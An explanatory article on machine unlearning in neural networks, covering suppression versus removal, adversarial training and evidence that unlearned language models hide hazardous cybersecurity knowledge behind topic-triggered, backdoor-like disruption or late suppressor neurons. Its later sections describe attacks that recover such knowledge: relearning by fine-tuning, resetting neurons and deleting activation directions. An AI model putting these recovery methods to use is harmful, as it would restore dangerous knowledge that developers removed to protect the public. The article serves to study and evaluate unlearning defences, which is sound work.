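# Is Adversarial Training Needed to Remove Knowledge from Neural Networks?

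## What it means to remove knowledge from a network

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network to remove chosen knowledge or abilities without retraining it from scratch. Demand for it comes from privacy law, copyright disputes and fear of misuse. A network that stops answering questions on a subject may still hold the answers in its weights. Researchers therefore distinguish suppression, in which the network still contains the knowledge but no longer shows it, from removal, in which an attacker gains nothing by searching the network for it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that many existing methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it. One proposed remedy is adversarial training, in which a developer trains the network against an opponent that keeps trying to bring the knowledge back. Whether removal requires adversarial training is a separate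 question from whether adversarial training achieves it.

### Networks, training and unlearning

A neural network consists of many simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by the strength of its connection, adds up the products and passes on a result. The connection strengths are the network's weights, and the results its neurons pass on for a particular input are its activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with every input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers of an image model might detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The pattern of activations in a layer is the network's internal representation of the input.

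Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. For a language model, the loss is usually high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. A training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

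Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives the model its broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images, to adapt the model to a particular purpose. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes the resulting knowledge as entangled across millions or billions of weights, so developers cannot delete a fact as they would delete a row in a database.

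Developers have two simpler options. They could filter the unwanted material out of the data and pretrain the model again, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider this impractical because the datasets are so large. Developers could also train the model to refuse, but the knowledge would remain available to anyone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal.

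Unlearning methods usually use a forget set of examples showing what the model should lose and a retain set showing what it should keep. A common method raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The reference model is the model before unlearning, with the unwanted knowledge intact. The natural comparison for the unlearned model is a never-trained model, meaning one trained in the same way but without the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call this model the oracle in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. For their experiments, they built pairs of small models, with the reference model pretrained on English and Korean text and the oracle pretrained on the English text alone.

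The comparison comes from privacy research, which defines it exactly. A model trained on a dataset D must lose the influence of a subset F. Training involves chance, so training on D defines a probability distribution over possible networks. Unlearning is exact if its results follow the same distribution as networks trained from scratch on D without F, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this guarantee. They object that requests to forget a topic have no definite F. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations, or film adaptations, and somebody has to decide which. They also worry about abilities that generalize beyond the data they were learned from. If a model learned to reason from mathematical solutions that the developer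 had no right to use, it may fail every question in that dataset after unlearning and still use that skill to solve many other hard problems.

Work on dangerous knowledge mostly uses the looser sense, in which the forget and retain sets are examples of what to remove and keep, and need not be part of the training data. Its standard benchmark is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, so random guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, because publishing truly hazardous questions would help attackers. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge for malicious use, while a high score is weaker evidence that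 a model has it, since the model might have the pieces but be unable to combine them. They prefer unlearning to refusal because a jailbreak could not extract knowledge the model no longer has. That argument holds only if a low score reflects missing knowledge, and Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability, with no retrained model for comparison.

### Three standards of removal

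Under the behavioural standard, a network has lost knowledge when its outputs no longer show it. In the weaker version, a tester asks questions from the forget set and counts failures, such as wrong choices or answers that share little wording with the true one. In the stronger version, the network's outputs must match those of a model never trained on that set. The two versions can conflict. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model never trained on the data may still give a partly correct answer from context. A model that refuses every question therefore gets a perfect score for forgetting but does not behave like one that never saw the data. On WMDP, a score far below 25%, the chance level, would also be suspicious, because a model has to tell right answers from wrong ones to avoid them so reliably.

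It has been clear since the early work on deep networks that removing information from a network's outputs may not remove it from the network. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) opens with the example of a handwritten-digit classifier whose output for "9" has been deleted. The classifier now labels every 9 as a random digit from 0 to 8, but its underlying layers may still recognise nines. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes the same point about current evaluations, noting that a model can satisfy every output-level measure while recoverable traces remain in its representations. Output measures are still useful for showing what leaks to people who can only query the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey, distinguishes three levels of unlearning. The lowest is behavioural suppression, which holds against such users under ordinary conditions. The highest requires that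 neither outputs nor representations contain the information, and it should hold even against an attacker who has the weights. The survey considers this level an open challenge for large language models.

Deeb and Roger express the informational standard as an equation. Let θ be the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure, and Y the answer to some question. The procedure has fully removed the answer if and only if

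I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. It equals zero exactly when the two are statistically independent.

Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. Suppose that in a second world every document gives 1949, and that a developer trains a network in each world and applies the same unlearning procedure to both. The two sets of weights will differ because training involves chance, but the differences should not depend on the year. The procedure has removed the fact if an inspector with unlimited time and full access to the weights can do no better than chance at telling which world a network came from. When both years are equally likely at the outset, knowing the year is worth one bit. An inspector who was right nine times in ten would show that the weights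 still carried at least 0.53 bits.

The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model that has unlearned when the World Health Organization was founded can still use basic history to rule out a date a million years ago. No one can directly calculate the mutual information for a large network, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. Deeb and Roger, for example, fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. If the attack recovers facts that the model could not have guessed or learned from the attack itself, the information was still in the model. If the attack fails, the information is probably absent, though a better attack might still find it.

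*Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) connects the informational and behavioural standards through a result called the data processing inequality. A network computes its outputs from its weights and an input, and this computation cannot add information about the forget set that the weights lack. Hence

information recovered from outputs ≤ information in the outputs about the forget set ≤ information in the weights about the forget set.

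If the weights contain no information about the forget set, the outputs therefore contain none either. The inequality doesn't imply the converse, because the weights can still contain a lot of information about the forget set when the outputs contain none.

Another standard is how much training it takes to bring the knowledge back. Researchers test this with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on the removed material. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a version called the Anamnesis Index, which divides the unlearned model's relearning time by that of a model retrained without the data. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning. A value of 0.1 would mean that the unlearned model needed a tenth as much training as the retrained model, so something left in its weights made relearning faster.

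The comparison with a model never trained on the knowledge is essential because an attacker with enough data and computing power can always train the ability in anew. Even a model pretrained on perfectly clean data can be fine-tuned on a dangerous dataset. Removal therefore cannot make relearning impossible, but it can at most make it take as much data and computing power as learning from scratch. Deeb and Roger object that researchers often lack this baseline, and without it, a recovery after, say, 50 training steps could mean either that the knowledge was still hidden in the model or that the model learned it quickly. For a leading system, the baseline would require a second development effort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of one at hundreds of millions of dollars.

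Slow relearning can also have causes other than missing knowledge. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives an upper bound on the relearning delay for mathematically well-behaved loss functions. The bound depends on how badly the model performs on the forget set and on the condition number, which measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. More uneven curvature slows gradient descent. Real networks do not meet the bound's assumptions, but it suggests that a method could slow relearning by making the loss curve more unevenly, without removing the knowledge.

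A similar effect may explain a result in *UNO* (2025), which covers unlearning in image generators. Each unlearned model, along with a control retrained without the forgotten class, received 50 training steps on a handful of examples of that class. Every unlearned model then produced less of the class than the control did on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA models evidently kept some information about the class. The MNIST models cannot have held less information than a network that never saw the data, so their resistance to relearning presumably came from an obstacle to training.

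Passing even the stronger behavioural test doesn't show that a lost ability is hard to relearn. Lee and colleagues trained a reference model to copy its oracle's outputs almost perfectly, but it still relearned the lost ability much faster than the oracle. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports a related gap between unlearning and retraining when 20% of an image classifier's training data had to be removed. After retraining without those images, the model's representations worked as well as the full model's on a new task, recognising flowers. Unlearning algorithms produced representations that worked less well, and performance fell further the more they differed from the retrained ones. The paper also constructs a simple case in which the full model relies on an easy shortcut. Retraining after deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data makes the model suppress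 the shortcut and learn a useful feature that the full model never had. To match retraining in that case, an unlearning method would have to add knowledge as well as remove it.

The informational standard and the standard based on recovery effort can also disagree, because mutual information ignores computing time. Suppose an unlearning procedure encrypted the founding year with a public key, stored the result in the weights, and destroyed the private key. The encrypted text would still determine the year, so the mutual information would be a full bit, but no realistic attacker could use it and relearning would be no faster than usual.

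How much a developer should care about the difference between suppression and removal depends on the threat. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial uses, as long as the model does not reproduce the material under expected conditions, while data protection law may require more. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to access, but they favour removal because resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure and researchers have overestimated it before. Their argument is strongest when the weights are public, since attackers can then fine-tune the model as much as they like and the developer cannot withdraw it.

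### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training became prominent as a defence for image classifiers, which changes too small for a person to notice can fool. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss, and E an average over the data. The set S contains the changes δ that the adversary may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner loop of training keeps the weights fixed and searches S for the change that maximizes the loss. In practice, it takes repeated small steps up the gradient and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

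If the worst-case loss is small, no change within S can fool the network on that data. This guarantee covers only changes within S, and it assumes that the inner search found the worst case, which nobody can verify for a network of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from up to 100,000 random points per image, and it kept reaching similar loss values. This is good evidence that the search came close to the worst case, but not proof. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

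For unlearning, the same two loops serve a different loss:

min over θ of [ max over a in A of F(θ, a) + λ·R(θ) ]

F measures how much of the unwanted knowledge the model shows under an attack a, R is the loss on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The set A might contain altered prompts, altered activations, or short runs of fine-tuning. The opponent can also be a classifier that tries to recover the unwanted knowledge from the model's activations. In each case the developer hopes that if even the strongest attack in A recovers none of the knowledge, the network no longer contains it.

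Adversarial training could be necessary for removing knowledge, sufficient, both, or neither, and the two claims need different evidence. It is necessary if no method without an adversary removes knowledge, so a single such method that works would refute necessity, even if adversarial training also works. It is sufficient if a network trained this way has in fact lost the knowledge. One attack that recovers the knowledge refutes sufficiency for that network and that choice of A. Sufficiency is much harder to support, because a better attack might succeed where earlier ones failed.

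### A toy example

The following network is an illustration with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. It has two weights and computes

y = g·k

where k is stored knowledge and g is a gate that controls how much of it reaches the output. At the start g = 0.5 and k = 2, so y = 1. Unlearning should bring the output to zero, and ½y² is a suitable loss. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

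dg/dt = −g·k² and dk/dt = −k·g².

At the start, the gate g shrinks at a rate of 2 and the knowledge k at only 0.5, although g is smaller. The squares g² and k² both fall at the rate 2g²k², so the difference k² − g² stays at its initial value of 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. As g approaches 0, the output disappears, but k falls only to √3.75, or about 1.94, which is 97% of its initial value.

The same behaviour occurs in larger networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient flow in fully connected networks preserves the difference between the squared sizes of the weights entering a neuron and those leaving it. Actual training takes finite steps, which break this conservation law, as *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) shows for a model with two factors. The effect is slight in this example, where k settles near 1.92 with a step size of 0.1.

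The closed gate passes the behavioural test but fails the others. Anyone who inspects the weights can read off k. Relearning is also quick. An attacker who trains the network toward y = 1 gets the output halfway there in 0.18 units of time, while a network that starts with both weights near zero, at g = k = 0.01, takes 4.6 units, about 25 times as long.

If an adversary can shift g by up to 1 in either direction before the loss is computed, the worst-case loss is ½(|g| + 1)²k². Closing the gate no longer brings the loss to zero, because at g = 0 the adversary can reopen it and the loss is still ½k². Under gradient flow, the gate reaches 0 when k has fallen to about 1.66. It stays there because moving either way would increase the worst-case loss. Meanwhile, k continues to fall to 0, so training against the adversary removes the knowledge itself.

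Suppose, however, that the network has a second gate h, also at 0.5, which the adversary cannot touch:

y = h·g·k

The worst-case loss becomes ½h²(|g| + 1)²k², which training can now reduce to zero by driving h to 0. h² and k² fall at equal rates whatever the adversary does to g, so k² − h² stays at 3.75 and k again ends near 1.94. If the adversary could also shift h, training would have to drive k to 0, but in a large network the developer has no list of the gates.

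## How standard unlearning hides knowledge inside the network

Most unlearning methods for language models lower a loss that depends either on the model's outputs or on its activations in one layer. Neither shows whether the weights still contain the knowledge, so training can reach a low loss while leaving the knowledge in place, as it did in the toy example. The common losses differ in how strongly they push the model away from the forget set and in when they stop.

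### Gradient difference

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives to a text y from the forget set, the method lowers

L_GA = average of log π(y) over the forget set.

A language model computes a score for every word that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes down the correct word's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. The push is 0.1 when the word's probability is 90% and 0.99 when it is 1%, so it grows as the word becomes less likely. It is strongest after the model has stopped giving the answer, and it never ends because log p has no lower limit.

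Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set, with λ setting its strength:

L_GD = L_GA + λ·L_retain

L_retain is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Ren and colleagues describe an alternative, the KL divergence between the new model's word probabilities and the reference model's, which is zero when the two models agree. Both versions penalise damage to what the developer wants to keep, but neither defines when the model has forgotten enough, so the developer has to stop the training or balance L_retain against the forgetting term.

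If the balance is wrong, the whole model can collapse. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent left the language model Zephyr-7B-β with 26% general accuracy, about what random guessing would get on four-option questions. A relearning attack then raised its general accuracy to 55%, so the attack partly repaired the model. A low score on dangerous questions is little evidence of successful unlearning if the model does equally badly on everything else.

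### NPO and SimNPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the forget text becomes less likely. It compares the model with the reference model through the ratio r = π(y)/π₀(y), where π₀ is the reference model's probability for the same text. The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

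2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start, r and the factor are both 1, and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. For a text of 100 words with β = 0.1, once the probability of each word has fallen by a fifth, r is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the factor is about 0.19. The loss approaches zero as r does, so the push weakens but never reaches zero. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO moves away from the original model exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, which is why it does less damage to other abilities.

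SimNPO drops the reference model and corrects for length:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−(β/|y|)·log π(y) − γ)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), |y| is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and γ is an optional margin. Let q be the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With γ = 0, the gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by (2/|y|)·q^β/(1 + q^β). For β = 3, q^β/(1 + q^β) falls from about 0.11 at q = 0.5 to 0.001 at q = 0.1. NPO's gradient weakens when a text has become much less likely than it was under the original model, while SimNPO's weakens when the text is unlikely in absolute terms. SimNPO therefore pushes only weakly on a passage to which the original model already gave a low probability, but NPO starts at full strength on every passage.

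### RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which the WMDP paper introduced with its benchmark, changes activations instead of probabilities. The developer picks a layer, draws a random direction u, and fixes a length c. Writing h for the layer's activations and h₀ for those of the reference model on the same text, the loss is

L_RMU = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on forget texts + α · average of ‖h − h₀‖² on retain texts.

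The forget term pulls the activations toward the target c·u with a force proportional to their distance from it, so the force disappears when they reach it. The retain term pulls activations on other texts back to their original values. The model's answers do not enter the loss. In the WMDP paper's procedure, training changes weights in only three neighbouring layers. The other layers keep their original weights, including any facts stored there, but on dangerous topics the later ones receive a meaningless vector instead of a representation of the question.

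Ren and colleagues therefore class RMU as suppression by design, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, because these two reverse the training that put it there. Whether they actually remove it has to be tested, and the evidence is clearest in networks small enough for researchers to interpret.

### Networks whose knowledge can be read

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise when a logical formula is true. A typical formula has 16 variables in four clauses, such as "x6 and x15 and x11 and x10", and is true whenever all the variables in at least one clause are true. After training, some first-layer neurons have clearly positive weights on the variables of a particular clause, so the clause is visible in the weights. Other neurons instead suppress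 false positives. Each clause stands for a piece of knowledge that a developer might want to remove.

The researchers tuned each unlearning method until the network never recognised the target clause but still recognised the rest. They then compared the clause's weights before and after using cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. After gradient ascent, the distance was 0.000 for the neurons that detect clauses and 0.002 for those that suppress false alarms. The distances were 0.004 and 0.017 after a second method, task vectors, which trains a copy of the network to recognise the clause better and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Both methods left the clause almost intact in the weights, even though the network no longer recognised it.

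Cosine distance ignores length, so it would also be zero if unlearning had shrunk all the clause's weights by the same factor. However, fine-tuning on only the other clauses restored the target within 60 passes through the data in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and 83% after task vectors, which suggests that the network still contained a usable encoding. For comparison, the researchers trained a new network to copy the old one without examples of the target clause. Its weights were at right angles to the originals, and fine-tuning on the other clauses never restored the target.

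Kodama and colleagues also measured how the weights moved during recovery after task-vector unlearning. When the fine-tuning data were unrelated to the target, at least 96% of the movement, on average, ran parallel to the original unlearning edit. For a clause of four variables, movement in a random direction would average about 42%, so random drift can't explain the recovery. Training on other material tended to undo the edit, presumably because the original weights had been a good solution for that material too.

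### Neurons in unlearned language models

Nobody can read a language model's facts from its weights this way, but researchers can compare its neurons before and after unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did so for public models trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. Their study came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic.

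In a language model, the representation of each word passes through the layers as a running total, called the residual stream. Each neuron adds to this total a fixed vector, set by its weights, multiplied by an activation that depends on the text. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output toward "John" both for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to remove a hacking fact might also remove a harmless one, and a retain loss that covered the harmless fact would discourage the deletion.

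The usual WMDP test lists four answers under the letters A to D and checks which letter the model picks. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer's text. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, some models scored close to the 25% chance level on the lettered version of the 1,987 questions. Without the letters, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, reports a similar gap found at Microsoft Research, where changed questions and strategic prompts gave different results from standard tests.

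A rate above one half is far above chance, which is strong evidence that something survived. But it may overstate how much knowledge of hacking survived. The correct answer sometimes reads more naturally than the wrong ones, and such questions are more likely to be among those the original model got right. Testing a model never trained on hacking would show how many questions can be answered from wording alone. This objection applies less to experiments that changed the models' internals.

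According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap found two main ways the models hid answers. Some models have something like a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that a developer or attacker has trained into a model. Here the trigger is the topic, so text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal calculations and spoils whatever follows. The methods with the lowest scores on the lettered test belong to this group, so the unlearning that does best by the standard measure seems to depend on recognising the forbidden subject.

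In the other group, the model appears to compute the answer about halfway through its layers and then suppress it near the output. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all produced this pattern. A set of neurons that had been active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times more active. With gradient ascent and NPO, training in reverse left the calculation of the answer largely in place and added suppression at the end, contrary to the intention that Ren and colleagues ascribe to these two methods.

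TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, fell into the same group. Neurons in the model it trained became up to several hundred times more active. Training against an adversary evidently did not prevent late suppression, and in this case it coincided with an extreme form of it. The suppression might still be hard to undo, because very large activations could obstruct an attacker's fine-tuning.

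### Restoring answers without teaching them

The models tested had about 460,000 neurons each. In several of them, resetting a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning brought some suppressed answers back to first place, 凤凰网 reports. However, the reset itself might have put the knowledge back, because the old neurons came from a model that knew the answers.

The companion work on facts makes this unlikely. For 15 of 18 test facts, researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to delete the fact. A few dozen neurons could hardly hold the answers to a range of unrelated questions, though they could easily hold a switch that affects all those answers. The test facts were general, such as who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. Facts about hacking could be stored in fewer neurons, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

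Deleting a direction from the activations gives cleaner evidence. If d is a vector of length 1, the operation replaces the activations h with

h − (h·d)·d

which removes the part of h that points along d and leaves the rest alone. Unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. For two methods called K-FADE and CUT, deleting it raised the share of questions with the correct answer in first place from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. The same subtraction applies to every question, so it cannot supply the individual answers.

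These models started below one half, so they were probably among the nine that failed the probability test. Failing that test therefore doesn't mean a model has lost the knowledge.

The 2024 post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* had described a similar effect in an RMU model, whose residual stream filled with junk on hazardous topics. Deleting one direction cleared most of the junk, made the model coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. The rest might be gone, or a deeper mechanism might be blocking it. The post favours the second explanation.

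*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) tested more directly whether such a direction contains the answers. The researchers unlearned an auxiliary set of facts and averaged the resulting change in activations at each layer to get a vector. They then subtracted a multiple of each vector from the activations of a model that had unlearned other facts. This recovered part of the forgotten material, even though the vectors were calculated without the facts being tested. Vectors calculated from English text also worked in other languages, particularly Chinese. The researchers chose the multiple that recovered the most, so their figures describe a well-tuned attack. Even so, the experiment indicates that unlearning different sets of facts changes the model in much the same way, as one would expect of a general switch.

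### Suppressor neurons

The knowledge can also stay in place while other neurons learn to cancel it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) calls these spurious unlearning neurons and found that existing methods create them. To find them, researchers estimate how much each weight contributes to an answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, use the formula

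A = θ · (∂ log p / ∂θ)

for each weight θ, where p is the probability of the answer. A is roughly how much log p would fall if the weight were set to zero. A positive value means that the weight promotes the answer, and a negative value means that it holds the answer back. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning takes the easiest path by recruiting weights that previously did little or nothing for the answer, and turning them into suppressors.

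The toy network shows how this can happen. Give it an extra weight s, so that

y = g·k + s

with s = 0 at the start and the other weights as before. The extra weight is dormant, and its contribution to the output is zero. Under gradient flow on the same loss, training ends with g at about 0.10, k at 1.94 and s at −0.20. The gate is still slightly open, but the suppressor cancels what comes through. The output is zero because contributions of 0.20 and −0.20 add up to nothing, and resetting s alone brings a fifth of the original output back.

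To stop training from creating suppressors, Li and colleagues calculate A for every weight on the forget set and strongly reduce updates to weights where A is zero or negative. Training must then lower the answer's probability mainly by changing the weights that promote it. If suppressors are the main reason unlearning is fragile, this restriction should make the knowledge much harder to recover.

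The results support this only weakly. On Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, fine-tuning on a fifth of the forget set after gradient ascent raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 37.4% to 45.1%. With the restriction, accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 31.0%. But the restricted version also used a different forgetting loss, from a method called CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), and CIR without the restriction rose only from 31.3% to 31.5%. So most of the improvement over gradient ascent on that test seems to come from the loss, not from blocking suppressors.

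The formula estimates the effect of changing one weight at a time and assumes that the effect is proportional to the change. If either of two weights can compensate for the loss of the other, both may appear unimportant, even though removing both would destroy the answer. A search based on A can find good candidates for suppressors, but we have to switch them off to find out whether they are hiding knowledge.

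### Dominant and minor components

To investigate why a change to one direction has such a large effect, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied principal component analysis to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

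Gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along the dominant components. To see how much of this a relearning attack undid, the researchers calculated for each component v

recovery = (h_u − h_r)·v / (h_u − h_o)·v

where h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. A value of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change along v, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. Recovery often exceeded 90% for the dominant components and was substantially lower for the minor ones. Other unlearning losses gave the same pattern.

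Xiao and colleagues explain both results with a simplified model in which small changes to the weights have proportional effects on the activations. If σ² is the variance along a component, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant, then

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T).

If one component has 100 times the variance of another, an attacker who has recovered 90% of the change along the larger one will have recovered only about 2% along the smaller, which would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90%. Many forget-set examples share the dominant directions, so their updates along those directions add up, while updates along minor directions differ between examples and largely cancel out. This may also explain why fine-tuning on a few forgotten facts can bring back others.

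The theory predicts that unlearning should last longer if it acts on the minor components. The researchers built such a method by removing the average direction and the leading components from the activations before calculating the loss. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. The researchers retrained the unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. MLP Breaking is a loss that pushes the output of a layer's neurons away from its original direction, and CIR removes dominant components from the weight updates.

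| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR, minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

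Changing the loss alone barely helped RMU, and models still recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The change helped more when combined with CIR. This is likely partly because a loss that targets minor components does not confine weight changes to those components, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. A weight update can affect other directions too. CIR acts on the update directly, and for MLP Breaking it made by far the largest difference. Dominant components therefore seem to affect how easily unlearning can be reversed, but changing the loss is not enough to keep training from altering them.

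Even where relearning is slow, the weights may still contain the knowledge, because the analysis only describes where activations moved.

### What linear probes can show

A common way to look for hidden knowledge is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model's own weights fixed. To test whether the model distinguishes true statements from false ones, the probe might calculate

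w·h + b

and predict "true" when the result is positive. Here h is the vector of activations, and the researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. They then test the probe on statements that it has not seen.

If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the answers in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information, because a probe only detects correlations. It also doesn't prove that the information is left over from the unwanted training, since a model that never had that training might also represent clues that help separate true statements from false ones. The natural control is to train the same kind of probe on such a model and see whether it does worse.

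Without such a model, researchers can at least compare the unlearned model with the original. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The unlearned model represented latent knowledge and answered questions about the books about as well as the original did. When a probe finds no drop, unlearning has evidently left that part of the representation intact, wherever it came from.

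A failed probe is much harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum of activations can extract. Suppose two activations are each either 1 or −1, and a statement is true when they match and false when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, neither activation alone predicts the answer, and a linear probe cannot classify all four correctly, but a classifier that multiplies the two activations can. Researchers can try more flexible probes, but these can also more easily learn the task from the labelled examples, so their success is less informative.

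The knowledge may also be somewhere the probe does not measure. When a model processes any one input, most of its knowledge stays unused in the weights. After successful RMU training, a probe on the disturbed layer would mostly detect the random target vector. The weights of later layers could still contain the facts, and those layers would use them if they received a normal representation of the question.

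In the toy network, the signal after the closed gate is 0 whatever the value of k, so no probe reading that signal, however flexible, can recover k. Activations, like outputs, can contain far less information about the forget set than the weights do, so even if a perfect classifier finds nothing in the activations, the weights may still hold a lot of that information.

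## How apparently forgotten knowledge is recovered

Probes can miss knowledge that is still in the weights, so researchers also attack the unlearned model as a whole. They fine-tune it or reword their questions, then count how many of the lost answers come back. It is hard to rule out that the attack itself supplied those answers.

### The held-out recovery test

Deeb and Roger designed their test to address this problem. A developer lists the facts the model should lose and splits them at random into two groups, T and V. The unlearning procedure targets both. An attacker then gets the unlearned model and the facts in T, fine-tunes the model on T, and tests it on V. If unlearning only blocked access to facts of this kind, training on T should restore access to the facts in V too.

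The facts have to be independent of each other, so that fine-tuning on T would not raise accuracy on V in a model that never learned either group. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help a model work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. But if T contained the date of Franco's death and V the date of the king's accession two days later, the attack would teach the model part of V, and a good score would not be evidence that unlearning had left knowledge behind.

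The developer's aim is then to find the unlearning procedure U that solves

min over U of [ max over attacks of E(accuracy on V after the attack) ]

where E is an average over random splits. This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the attacker appears only in the test, after unlearning has finished.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

- Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
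- MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, which the researchers grouped into ten categories with little in common. Four categories made up T, one made up V, and the other five served as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, after a strict filter for questions that overlap or test the same skill.
- Random Birthdays pairs randomly generated names with random years of birth.

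The model, Llama 3 8B, had learned the first three sets of facts in pretraining, but the researchers had to teach it the birthdays by fine-tuning. In each case, T held 628 questions and V held 157.

The three unlearning methods tested were gradient difference, RMU, and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options as facts. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the final test used multiple-choice questions. The main results cover models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

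The measure of success for the attack is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T).

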